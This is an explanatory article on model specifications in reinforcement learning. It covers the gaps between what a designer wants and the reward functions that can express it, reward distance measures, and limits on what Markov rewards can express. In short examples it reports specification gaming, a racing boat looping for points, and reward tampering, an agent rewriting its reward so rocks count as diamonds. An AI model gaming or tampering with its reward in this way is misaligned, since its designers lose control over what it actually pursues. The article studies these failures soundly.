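# Model specifications in reinforcement learning: the best available reward function and its distance from what the designer wants

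## What is a model specification?

Reinforcement learning is a method for training a computer program to make a sequence of decisions. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and gradually learns behaviour that earns a larger total. People have used it to make robots walk and to play checkers and chess. The numbers are the *reward*, and the designer decides what earns them. A designer who wants a tidy office but rewards a robot for each can it collects should expect it to learn to collect cans, which may not make the office tidy.

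To set a reward, the designer has to state the objective in some formal language, a *formalism*, which may not be able to express everything the designer wants. The *model specification* is the objective that comes closest to what the designer wants, out of all those the formalism can express. Krakovna and Kumar (2019) gave the term this meaning in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, where they were trying to merge two ways of classifying the failures of AI systems. One of them starts from Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure loses its value once people make it a target.

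The term is unrelated to OpenAI's "Model Spec", a public document on how the company's language models should behave. It also differs from the statistical term, which refers to the choice of variables and functional form for a regression.

### Markov decision processes

Most work in reinforcement learning uses one formalism, the Markov decision process (MDP). In Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that picks up empty drink cans in an office. The robot chooses what to do based on its battery charge, so this MDP has two *states*, high and low. There are three *actions*: search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or go home and recharge, which the robot can do only when the charge is low. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state. A search that starts on high charge may leave the battery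 high or run it down to low. One that starts on low charge may drain it completely, and then a person has to rescue the robot. The *reward* is one point for each can and minus three for a rescue.

"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that affects the future. If the robot's motor wore out with use, and this made the robot find fewer cans, the state would have to include the wear.

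The last ingredient is the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and takes actions a₀, a₁, a₂ there, its *return* is

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for the discount. It keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends, and it favours agents that get to the point. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84. With γ at 0 the agent attends to nothing beyond its next reward.

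A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. Transitions are random, so the same policy can produce different returns, and researchers judge it by the average. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the usual notation for the expected return of π, J(π) = E[G]. The agent's goal is to find a policy that maximizes J.

An example with invented numbers for the can robot shows how much depends on the reward. Suppose a search collects two cans on average, or none if it flattens the battery, and waiting collects one. Each search has an even chance of running the battery down a level, and γ is 0.9. Let H and L be the expected returns from high and low charge under the policy "search when high, recharge when low". Then H = 2 + 0.9(½H + ½L), and L = 0.9H because recharging earns nothing and leads back to high charge. This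 gives H ≈ 13.8, the highest return any policy can achieve from high charge. A robot that always waits gets 10, and one that always searches gets 8.75 from high charge because rescue penalties reduce its return.

Removing the three-point penalty for a rescue raises the reckless policy from 8.75 to 15.5 and makes it the best one available, although the office, the cans and the battery haven't changed. An agent that optimises this reward will repeatedly run its battery flat, and people will have to fetch it each time. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on automating reward design, goes as far as to claim that the choice of reward function entirely determines the behaviour an agent learns.

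An MDP without its reward, written MDP/R, describes a world's states, actions, transition probabilities and starting point, but not the objective. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) uses this notation in a study of how to infer a person's rewards from their actions. The model specification is, roughly, the best reward function a designer could add to the MDP/R.

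### Ideal, design and revealed

The vocabulary of "specifications" dates from September 2018, when DeepMind's safety researchers started a blog. In the first post, which Vika (2018) announced on the forum LessWrong in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini divided technical AI safety into three areas: specification (defining what the system is for), robustness and assurance. Within specification, they distinguished three versions of a system's objective. The *ideal specification* is a perfect description of what the designer wants, though it may never be written down. The *design specification* is the objective the designer actually supplies, such as a reward function. The *revealed specification* is the objective an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, summarise the three as wishes,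 blueprint and behaviour.

Ortega, Everitt and colleagues (2017) had already worked on a simpler version of the idea. They built small test environments in which the agent received a reward, while a separate performance function, hidden from the agent, measured what the researchers wanted. They classed a problem as one of specification if the reward and the performance function differed, and as one of robustness if the two agreed but the agent still did badly.

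*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, illustrates the three levels with a robot that has to move a mug. Ideally, the robot moves the mug to its new place within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification might be a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. The third level is what the robot actually does. The formula already falls short of what the designer wants, since keeping away from a glass is a proxy for not breaking it.

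*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) attributes the whole gap between ideal and design to misspecification, which it defines as a mistake by the designer. That is fair when the designer could have written something better. But a designer can also write the best formula the formalism permits and still miss the ideal, and the three levels don't distinguish this case from a mistake.

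### Five levels and four gaps

Krakovna and Kumar refine this scheme by adding the model specification between ideal and design, and an *implementation specification* between design and revealed. The table extends Rudner and Toner's mug example, which covers ideal, design and revealed, to all five levels.

| Level | What it is | The mug robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal specification | A perfect description of what the designer wants | The mug arrives in time and nothing breaks |
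| Model specification | The closest objective to the ideal that the formalism can state | The best possible reward over the positions, speeds and times in the robot's state |
| Design specification | The objective the designer writes down or learns from data | An incentive to keep clear of objects, with penalties for slowness and for a wrong destination |
| Implementation specification | The version a computer can execute, including the code for agent and environment | The compiled control program and simulator |
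| Revealed specification | The objective that best accounts for the behaviour | Whatever the robot's movements turn out to achieve |

For reinforcement learning, they define the model specification as the reward function, over the state space of a given MDP/R, that best captures the human designer's preferences. Because the MDP/R is given, the designer takes the states, actions and transitions as fixed and chooses only the reward.

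"Best captures" is looser, and Krakovna and Kumar do not define it precisely. The *reward design problem*, which *MLREF* adopts from earlier work, is a closely related idea with an exact definition. It has a set of candidate rewards, a training algorithm that turns each candidate R into a policy π_R, and a fitness function F that scores policies on the real task. The best reward is the candidate whose policy scores highest, or R* = argmax F(π_R). Under this definition, the best reward depends on the training algorithm as well as on what the designer wants, whereas Krakovna and Kumar's wording does not include a training algorithm.

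The five levels have four gaps between them. Krakovna and Kumar match the first three gaps to the regressional, extremal and causal forms of Goodhart's law, though they had some doubts about the match.

The *ideal-model gap* is the difference between what the designer wants and the best specification the chosen formalism can express. Krakovna and Kumar describe the task as choosing a model that is tractable but still expressive enough to approximate the ideal. A formalism can fail at this even in a tiny world. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) repeats an example, taken from earlier work, that has two states and two actions. The designer accepts any policy that takes different actions in the two states and rejects any policy that takes the same action in both. No single-number reward on states and actions makes both acceptable policies optimal and the others suboptimal,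 because such a reward scores each choice separately and the designer cares about how the two choices fit together. If the agent keeps visiting both states, both acceptable policies can be optimal only if either action is optimal in either state. The agent could then take the same action in both states without losing any reward.

The *model-design gap* is the gap between the model and design specifications, which arises when the formalism could have expressed a better objective than the one the designer supplied. Rudner and Toner recount a well-known case in which a boat in a racing video game learned to loop endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, because looping earned more points than finishing the race. DeepMind calls this specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an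 objective without the outcome its author intended. The game's states presumably contained enough information to reward the boat for getting round the course, which would have served the designers better.

Designers also have limited time. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) assumes that people could specify their own preferences exactly if they had enough time. With almost no time, a person is uncertain which specification is right, which the paper calls "specification uncertainty". More time would help with the model-design gap, but not for the designer in the two-state example above, because no better reward exists there.

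The next gap, the *design-implementation gap*, occurs when the objective is sound on paper but its implementation is flawed. In Krakovna and Kumar's example, a small world contains rocks and diamonds, and the designer writes a reward for delivering diamonds to a goal area. However, the program lets the agent change the reward function so that rocks count too. This raises the reward without increasing the number of diamonds delivered. Krakovna and Kumar call such cases tampering, a category that includes bugs that let an agent overwrite its own reward.

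The last gap is the *implementation-revealed gap*, where the objective is right and the code runs as it should, but training still produces an agent that pursues something else. Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields protect the agent but earn no points. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters are almost always present, and then ran it for 200 steps. Even after it had destroyed all the monsters, as it often did, the agent kept gathering shields, and it collected fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had seen enough monster-free time to behave properly. Krakovna and Kumar place robustness problems in this gap. Shah and colleagues, who include both Krakovna and Kumar, instead measure the failure directly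 from the design level to the revealed level, so the five levels have not replaced the three even for the people who proposed the five.

### The broken vase

The ideal-model and model-design gaps are the easiest of the four to confuse, because in both cases a faithful agent does something its designer dislikes. The example of a broken vase shows the difference.

Suppose an owner wants a robot to carry a parcel to the far door of a hall without breaking a vase, which the owner moves from day to day. The state records only the robot's position and whether it has the parcel. The robot goes through the same states and takes the same actions on Monday and Tuesday. The vase is out of the way on Monday, but on Tuesday it is in the robot's path and the robot knocks it over. Every reward function R(sₜ, aₜ) gives the two runs the same return, even though the owner thinks Tuesday's run went worse.

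No reward over these states can protect the vase directly. A designer can protect it indirectly by penalizing the robot for entering the part of the hall where the vase usually stands, which would save the vase on some days and cause pointless detours on others. If a reward with this penalty is the best available, it is the model specification, and the remaining breakages are part of the ideal-model gap.

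Even if the state records where the vase stands and whether it is whole, the designer might forget about the vase and reward only deliveries. The robot would then smash it just as before, and the outcome would not reveal which state space the engineers had used. This time, though, the designer could have written a better reward by adding a large enough penalty for any step that breaks the vase. The model specification includes such a penalty and the design specification does not, so the loss belongs to the model-design gap.

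This division follows from the definitions, but Krakovna and Kumar do not make it. They file side effects, such as a broken vase, under the model-design gap throughout, and describe the reward there as flat in the direction of the vase. Many outcomes then tie for the highest reward, and the designer would not have picked most of them. That description fits the case of the forgetful designer well. It also fits the robot with no vase in its state, except that its designer has no way to make the reward depend on the vase.

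The forgetful designer needs to add one term to the reward. The other designer needs a new MDP whose state includes the vase, which might require a camera or another sensor. This need is not unusual. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a theoretical study of when rewards can express goals, keeps the designer's observations separate from the agent's and allows the designer to observe more than the agent does.

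The discussion so far assumes a fixed state space, but someone has to choose it. Kenton and colleagues count the environment, the reward function and the training algorithm as parts of the specification a designer provides. By that definition, leaving the vase out of the state could be as much the designer's mistake as leaving it out of the reward.

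## What makes one reward function the "best" proxy?

Krakovna and Kumar's definition leaves open how to measure a reward function's closeness to the ideal. Researchers use at least four measures.

*Regret* is the U* of the best policy available minus the U* of the policy the agent adopts. A designer who minimises regret at the proxy's optimum cares only about the policy that earns the most proxy reward. Matching the designer's *policy ordering* is more demanding, because the proxy has to rank every pair of policies, including bad ones, as the designer would. A designer can also compute a distance between two reward functions without training an agent on either. For rewards learned from data, the usual measure is statistical fit. People judge examples of behaviour, and the designer keeps the reward that best predicts their judgements.

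These measures can favour different rewards even in a world with only four possible runs.

### Two junctions

A robot turns left or right at each of two successive junctions. The designer wants the two turns to match, so U* is 1 for left-left (LL) and right-right (RR) and 0 for LR and RL. The state records only which junction the robot is at.

A reward over these states pays some amount for the first turn and some amount for the second, and the value V of a run is the sum. LL and RR together contain one left turn and one right turn at each junction, and so do LR and RL. Whatever the payments are, the totals must agree:

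V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL)

Under U* the left side is 2 and the right side is 0, so no Markov reward matches U* on every run. The table compares three candidate rewards without discounting.

| | U* | 0.25 for every turn | 0.5 for each left turn | 0.5 for left first, 0.5 for right second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| RR | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| LR | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| RL | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
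| Squared error | | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| U* of the run the robot picks | | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |

The flat reward in the second column is the best fit by least squares. Going left is worth as much as going right when averaged over the other turn, so the closest additive fit gives every run the overall mean of 0.5. A flat reward gives the robot no guidance, so if it breaks ties by tossing a coin at each junction, its turns will match half the time.

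A reward of 0.5 for each left turn fits worse, mainly because it gives RR a value of 0, but a robot that maximises it goes left twice and achieves U* = 1. The reward in the last column has the same squared error, but it sends the robot left and then right, for a U* of 0. Squared error therefore ranks the useless reward first and the perfect and worst rewards equally.

Counting agreements on the policy ordering doesn't identify a best proxy either. U* ranks LL and RR strictly above LR and RL, which gives four comparisons. Changing the first turn from right to left raises U* if the second turn is left and lowers it if the second turn is right, but it changes an additive reward by the same amount in both cases. A reward that assigns more to one turn at a junction therefore orders one pair of policies correctly and another incorrectly. If correct comparisons count +1, incorrect ones −1 and ties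 0, all three rewards in the table score 0.

Statistical fit also depends on which runs people have judged. Suppose they have scored LL, RR and RL but never LR. An additive reward can match all three scores exactly only by giving LR a value of 2, and the robot will then choose LR, which nobody has scored. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that accuracy on a test set holds only for the distribution of the test data, and that optimising a reward moves the agent away from that distribution.

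Choosing by regret gives the right reward here, but regret is hard to measure. The usual method is to train an agent on the proxy and observe its behavior. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) argue that this takes a lot of computation and can mislead. A good reward looks bad if training fails, and a bad reward can look good if its faults don't show in the test environment. They therefore looked for a way to compare the reward functions directly.

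### Distances between reward functions

Skalse and colleagues explain why the L₂ distance, the obvious way to compare two reward functions, fails. It combines the squared differences between their rewards on every transition, so multiplying every reward by a thousand moves a function a long way without changing how it ranks policies. If the rewards are all tiny, R and −R are close together even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

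*Potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999, is a less obvious way of changing a reward without changing its ranking of policies. The designer chooses a number Φ(s), the potential, for each state and replaces the reward by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Over a whole run the extra terms cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), the second step takes γΦ(s₁) away again, and in the end only −Φ(s₀) is left. Every policy loses the same amount from a given starting state, so their order stays the same.

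Suppose the can-collecting robot's high-charge state has a potential of 1.5 and its low-charge state a potential of 0, with γ still at 0.9. The reward for recharging rises from 0 to 1.35, and the reward for any step from high to low charge falls by 1.5. Starting from high charge, the best policy's return drops from 13.8 to 12.3, that of always waiting from 10 to 8.5, and that of always searching from 8.75 to 7.25. All three returns fall by the same amount, so the policies keep their ranking even though the rewards look quite different.

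The designer can also make the reward depend on the next state without altering any policy's expected return, as long as the average reward for each action in each state stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution. For example, a search from high charge collects two cans on average, and the battery is equally likely to stay high or run down, so the designer could give four points if it stays high and none if it runs down. In a fixed environment, two reward functions order policies the same way exactly when some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turns one into the other.

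Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes the effects of shaping and scale in two steps. It first converts each reward to a standard form,

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the user chooses. If shaping raises Φ(s), the reward for leaving s by any route falls. The first term and the average reward for leaving s fall by the same amount, and the formula subtracts one from the other, so the change cancels. A similar cancellation removes Φ(s′). EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a *coverage distribution* of transitions and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for perfect correlation and 1 for perfect opposition, and the scale of the rewards drops out.

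A small EPIC distance limits regret. If π_A and π_B are optimal for rewards R_A and R_B, Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent judged by R_A loses at most

16K‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

by following π_B instead of π_A. D is the EPIC distance, ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of the reward, and K is the largest factor by which either optimal policy visits a transition more often than the coverage distribution does. The bound can be very loose. With uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. That is 12 for the can robot, which makes the multiplier 16 × 12 × 10 = 1,920. No two policies in that world can differ in return by more than 50, so the bound rules something out only when the distance is very small.

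EPIC does not use the transition probabilities, so the bound also covers environments that the designer hasn't seen. But this also means that EPIC evaluates rewards on transitions that may never occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises this, arguing that a learned reward is often inaccurate outside its training distribution. The paper's alternative, DARD, accounts for the transitions but has no regret bound.

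STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a whole family of distances. Each one fixes an environment, reduces every reward to a standard form that removes both shaping and S′-redistribution, divides by its size, and measures how far apart the results are. One way to standardise is to pick any reference policy π, compute its expected return V^π(s) from each state, and replace the reward for action a in state s by

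E[R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′)] − V^π(s)

This is how much better it is to take the action once and then follow π than to follow π from the start.

Skalse and colleagues prove bounds in both directions. Let R₁ be the designer's reward, R₂ the proxy, J₁ and J₂ the expected returns under them, and d the STARC distance. If an agent moves from π₁ to a policy π₂ that the proxy rates at least as highly, the designer loses at most

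J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ C · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

for some constant C. There is also always some pair of policies for which the loss is at least a smaller constant times the same quantity. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. The bound covers every such pair of policies, whereas Gleave and colleagues' covers only the optimal ones. It also scales with the difference between the designer's best and worst outcomes. EPIC's scales with the size of the reward function, which a large potential can inflate without changing what is at stake.

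Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance could give a lower bound on regret in every environment. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, and rewards depend only on states, then all policies have the same expected return and regret is zero for any proxy. The objection doesn't apply to STARC because its distances depend on the environment.

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance with the same norms. Different norms raised the STARC figure to 0.873, while a variant of EPIC with badly chosen norms had a correlation of 0.052. In a continuous robot-arm task, sampling noise produced an estimated distance of about 0.9 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, when the true distance is 0. The estimates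 still put the five test rewards in the expected order.

Skalse and colleagues describe their result as essentially a complete answer to how to measure the distance between rewards. Any measure with bounds in both directions must be within constant factors of theirs. But those factors can change which of two similar candidates is closer, so the best proxy can still depend on which STARC distance is used.

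A more basic problem with using either distance to define the model specification is that EPIC and STARC compare one reward function with another, and in the two-junction world U* is not a reward function over the given states. The designer could make U* a reward by moving to a larger MDP whose state also records the first turn, and giving one point for a second turn that matches it. But the proxy, which pays 0.5 for each left turn, must then be far from U* on any STARC distance, because a robot that switches from RR to LR raises its proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 while U* falls from 1 to 0, the largest loss possible. Yet the policy that maximizes the proxy, always turning left, also maximizes U*. These distances suit the model-design gap, where both the better objective and the one supplied are rewards in the same formalism. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*,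 leave open how much regret an agent might incur from a reward that only approximates an inexpressible task.

### Writing the answer into the reward

Skalse and Abate show in Proposition 1 that a set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if each state can be given a non-empty list of permitted actions such that the set contains exactly the policies that take only permitted actions.

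For any list, one such reward gives 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other. This reward is never positive, so no policy can have an expected return above 0, and a policy that keeps to the list has a return of exactly 0. A policy that has some chance of leaving the list at step t loses γᵗ times that chance, so its expected return is below 0. The converse holds because any reward gives each state one or more actions with the highest long-run value, and an optimal policy may choose among those in any proportions.

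Suppose the designer's ideal policy is *deterministic* and *stationary*, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. If the list for each state contains only that action, then any optimal policy must behave like the ideal one. In the two-junction world, the designer can assign a reward of 0 to left and −1 to right at both junctions, and a robot that optimises this reward will go left twice. Regret at the optimum is then zero, so by that measure there is no ideal-model gap, even though no Markov reward reproduces U*.

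To write this reward, however, the designer has to know the ideal action in every state, and someone who knows that could program the robot directly. For a game like chess, the designer would need the best move in every position, but finding those moves was the reason for using reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate regard the question of expressing a task as "rather trivial" if it only requires making one such policy optimal.

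Even a designer with all the answers can't always close the gap this way, because the ideal policy may need memory. Suppose the floor at the first junction is slippery and the robot slides left or right at random. It can match its turns only if it remembers which way it slid. A Markov reward function gives the same reward for a left turn at the second junction whatever happened at the first, so the robot would gain nothing by using a memory, and without using one it would match its turns half the time.

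An ideal policy that needs randomness causes a similar problem. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. If that mixture is optimal, by Proposition 1 all three moves are on the list, so always playing rock is optimal too.

Choosing a reward is harder still when it has to work in many environments. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and its reward looks correct. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. Skalse and Abate prove that for some instructions, such as always being able to return to the start, a suitable reward exists for any one known environment, but no single reward works in all of them.

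The last difficulty is that the agent may stop short of the optimum. The can robot's best policy is to search on high charge and recharge on low. A reward of 0 for these actions and −1 for all others makes that policy optimal, but it can rank other policies differently from the original reward. Starting from high charge, always waiting earns −10 because every step is a mistake, while always searching earns −4.5 because searching is a mistake only on low charge. Under the original reward, always waiting earns 10 and always searching earns 8.75. If training ends before the agent finds the best policy and leaves it with a choice between these two, the new reward will favour always searching, which repeatedly runs the battery flat, even though that reward was built from perfect knowledge of the ideal policy.

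Skalse and Abate require a reward to reproduce the whole policy ordering because the agent usually can't find the optimal policy in complex environments. The reward therefore has to correctly rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

### Rewards for limited agents

Another response is to accept the agent's limits and look for the reward that gets the best results from that particular agent. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) call this the *optimal reward*. As in the reward design problem, it is the candidate with the highest fitness, but here fitness is a score for the agent's whole history, including its mistakes while learning, averaged over a distribution of environments. The agent never receives the fitness score.

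For their first experiment, Singh and colleagues built a grid of 36 squares divided by walls into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for each step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

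The best of these gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 when it was thirsty but fed, and 0.5 when it was neither. Unlike the fitness function, this reward depends on whether the agent is thirsty. Every reward that outperformed the best one based on fitness alone penalized being thirsty while hungry, and the ideal penalty was small, at 0.04. Agents rewarded too much for quenching their thirst drank more and ate less.

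With unlimited experience, Q-learning converges on the optimal policy for whatever reward it receives, so a reward based on fitness would have been enough in the long run. The thirst penalty helped because the agent's lifetime was finite. Sorg, Singh and Lewis tested this explanation in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010) by varying the agent's limits. Their agent hunted for worms in a grid of three dead-end corridors. When it ate a worm, a new one immediately appeared at the end of another corridor. The designer's objective was the number of worms eaten, and the agent could plan only a set number of steps ahead. The alternative reward functions combined a reward for eating with a bonus for actions the agent had not taken recently in its current position.

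The best combined reward did at least as well as the designer's objective at every planning depth. It made no difference at depth 0, where the agent acted at random, or at depth 8 and beyond, where the agent could always see far enough to reach a worm. At the depths in between, it helped a great deal. Sometimes an agent with the combined reward did at least as well as one that planned two steps further with the designer's objective.

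In a second experiment, the agent could plan ahead without limit, but it couldn't see the worm until it reached the worm's square.

| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Rewarded for eating only | 0.0000086 |
| Acting at random | 0.0060 |
| Best combined reward | 0.0745 |
| Unlimited agent that tracks where the worm could be | 0.1153 |

Using the designer's objective as the reward produced an agent roughly 700 times worse than a random one. The best combined reward put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on novelty, and it recovered about two-thirds of what the unlimited agent achieved. Part of the gain probably came from letting the reward depend on history. The novelty bonus depends on when the agent last took an action, which its observations did not include, so the reward was not Markov over the agent's own states.

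Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's objective. The results from depth 8 onwards are consistent with this. For a limited agent, the reward that best describes the designer's wishes can differ from the one that best achieves them.

The same point is a problem for EPIC and STARC. A can robot that looks only one step ahead chooses whichever action has the highest immediate expected reward. Under the original reward, it searches when its charge is high and waits when its charge is low, because waiting earns 1 and recharging earns 0. It never recharges, and its return from high charge is 11.8. Under the shaped reward from earlier, recharging earns 1.35, so the robot recharges when its charge is low. It then follows the best policy, and its return under the original reward is 13.8. EPIC and STARC assign the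 two rewards a distance of zero because both rewards rank all policies in the same order, but this robot does better with the shaped reward.

Searching for such rewards takes a lot of computation. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a method that adjusts the reward during the agent's lifetime. All these experiments relied on an objective the researchers could compute. A designer who can't write U* down would have to judge the resulting behaviour some other way.

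### Approximation, estimation and optimisation

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives a statistical account of why machine learning in general falls short of the best possible result. Let L be the error that training is meant to minimise, measured on the situations the system will meet in use. The excess of L over its lowest possible value is the sum of three non-negative parts. *Approximation error* arises because the system can represent only some functions, and the best of them may not be the best of all. *Estimation error* arises because the training data are a finite and perhaps biased sample. *Optimisation error* arises because the algorithm stops before it finds the best fit to the data.

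For a reward learned from human judgements, these match the gaps between specifications fairly well. The formalism permits only some reward functions, and the error of the best one corresponds to the ideal-model gap. Limited data and incomplete fitting produce a reward worse than the best available, which corresponds to the model-design gap. More data and longer training can reduce the model-design gap but not the ideal-model gap.

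Maier and colleagues use the split differently. In their version, the functions are the trained systems, so all three errors arise after the designer has chosen an objective. They treat the distance between that objective and the designer's true goal as a separate problem, and they point out that bounding the three errors does not bound how badly the system performs on the true goal.

Approximation error also has a remedy, a larger network, that often doesn't work for the ideal-model gap. Maier and colleagues note that large enough neural networks can probably approximate a broad class of functions to any desired accuracy. But a network of any size that computes a reward from the junction and the turn can't reward matching turns, because its input doesn't include the other turn.

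Unavoidable and avoidable error can be added together only if the designer measures both in the same units. In squared error, the flat reward for the two-junction robot has an unavoidable error of 1, and a designer who rewards each left turn with 0.5 adds an avoidable error of 0.5. But the flat reward has an average regret of 0.5, while the left-turn reward has a regret of zero. The robot therefore does better when the designer moves away from the least-squares model specification.

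## Which preferences can no reward function over the given states express?

In 2004 Richard Sutton stated the *reward hypothesis*, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. If this held without restriction, some reward would always match the designer's ideal. The robot at the two junctions is a counterexample if the reward may depend only on the given states. The example doesn't show how common such cases are, or whether a sensible designer would have preferences of this kind.

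### Three kinds of task

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who writes a reward to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob. The task can take one of three forms. Alice can name a *set of acceptable policies*, and a reward expresses this task if it makes all of them optimal and every other policy worse. She can give an *ordering of policies*, which may leave some pairs uncompared. Or she can order *trajectories*, which are runs of a fixed number of steps. She could then ask Bob to reach the goal within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty. Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic policies and judge each by its expected return from the starting state.

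Each form includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. For example, suppose the acceptable policies for a robot on a grid are those that move in the same direction from every square. If the robot may start in any square, a reward that makes "always north" and "always east" both optimal has to make north and east equally good everywhere. A robot that switches between them then earns just as much, even though its policy is not acceptable.

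Two comparisons between policies can be enough to create an ordering that no reward function over the given states can express. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms and can work fast or slowly in each. Alice prefers that the robot work fast in both rooms rather than slowly in the first and fast in the second, which requires a higher reward for working fast in the first room. She also prefers that it work slowly in both rooms rather than fast in the first and slowly in the second, which requires a higher reward for working slowly in the first room. The two junctions give an example of an ordering of trajectories that no such reward function can express.

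Reward functions also cannot express preferences about what a robot would do in states it never reaches. For example, Alice might accept a policy only if the robot would brake in a corridor that it never enters. Two policies that differ only in that corridor have the same expected return under every reward function, so no reward function can favor one over the other.

Alice can express some tasks with a reward function only if she lets the acceptable policies earn different returns. Suppose she accepts every policy in a two-state world except the one that takes action 2 in both states. If the three acceptable policies must earn equal returns, the fourth earns the same return, because switching from action 1 to action 2 doesn't change the return in either state. If they only have to earn more than the fourth, she can reward action 1. Allowing unequal returns doesn't help when she accepts only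 the policies that take different actions in the two states. Abel and colleagues show that no choice of discount factor or transition probabilities makes that task expressible either.

### Building a reward or proving that none exists

Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that finds a suitable reward whenever there is one. It starts from a policy's *visit vector*, ρ, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, on average and with later visits discounted. The expected return is then

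J(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Once Alice has computed the visits, "this policy earns more than that one" becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, looks for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest possible margin. If that margin is zero, no reward expresses the task.

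Listing every inequality for a set of acceptable policies would take too long, since even a world with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, more than a million. Abel and colleagues therefore compare the acceptable policies only with their *fringe*, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. In this world, each acceptable policy has at most 30 such neighbours.

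Constraining the fringe is enough because an agent can turn any policy into an optimal one by a series of single-state changes, none of which makes it worse. If a series started from an acceptable policy and ended at an unacceptable optimum, it would have to leave the acceptable set through the fringe. That step would make the policy worse, because the program makes every fringe policy worse than every acceptable one. So the optimum is acceptable. A series that starts from an unacceptable policy must therefore enter the acceptable set from a fringe policy. The starting policy is no better than that fringe policy, so it is also worse than every acceptable one.

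The running time is polynomial in the length of the task description, though that description would have over a million entries if it were a complete policy ordering for the ten-state world. Alice also needs to know the transition probabilities, and the rewards must be free to take any value. If she may use only a finite set of rewards, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

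Abel and colleagues tested how often a reward exists by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of a small environment, usually one with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, at least one set had no Markov reward that could express it. The share of expressible sets fell as the sets grew larger and as their policies became less alike, and it was higher when the acceptable policies were allowed to earn different returns. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not limited to contrived examples. But the sets were drawn at random, not chosen for a purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how often Markov rewards would fail to express a real designer's task.

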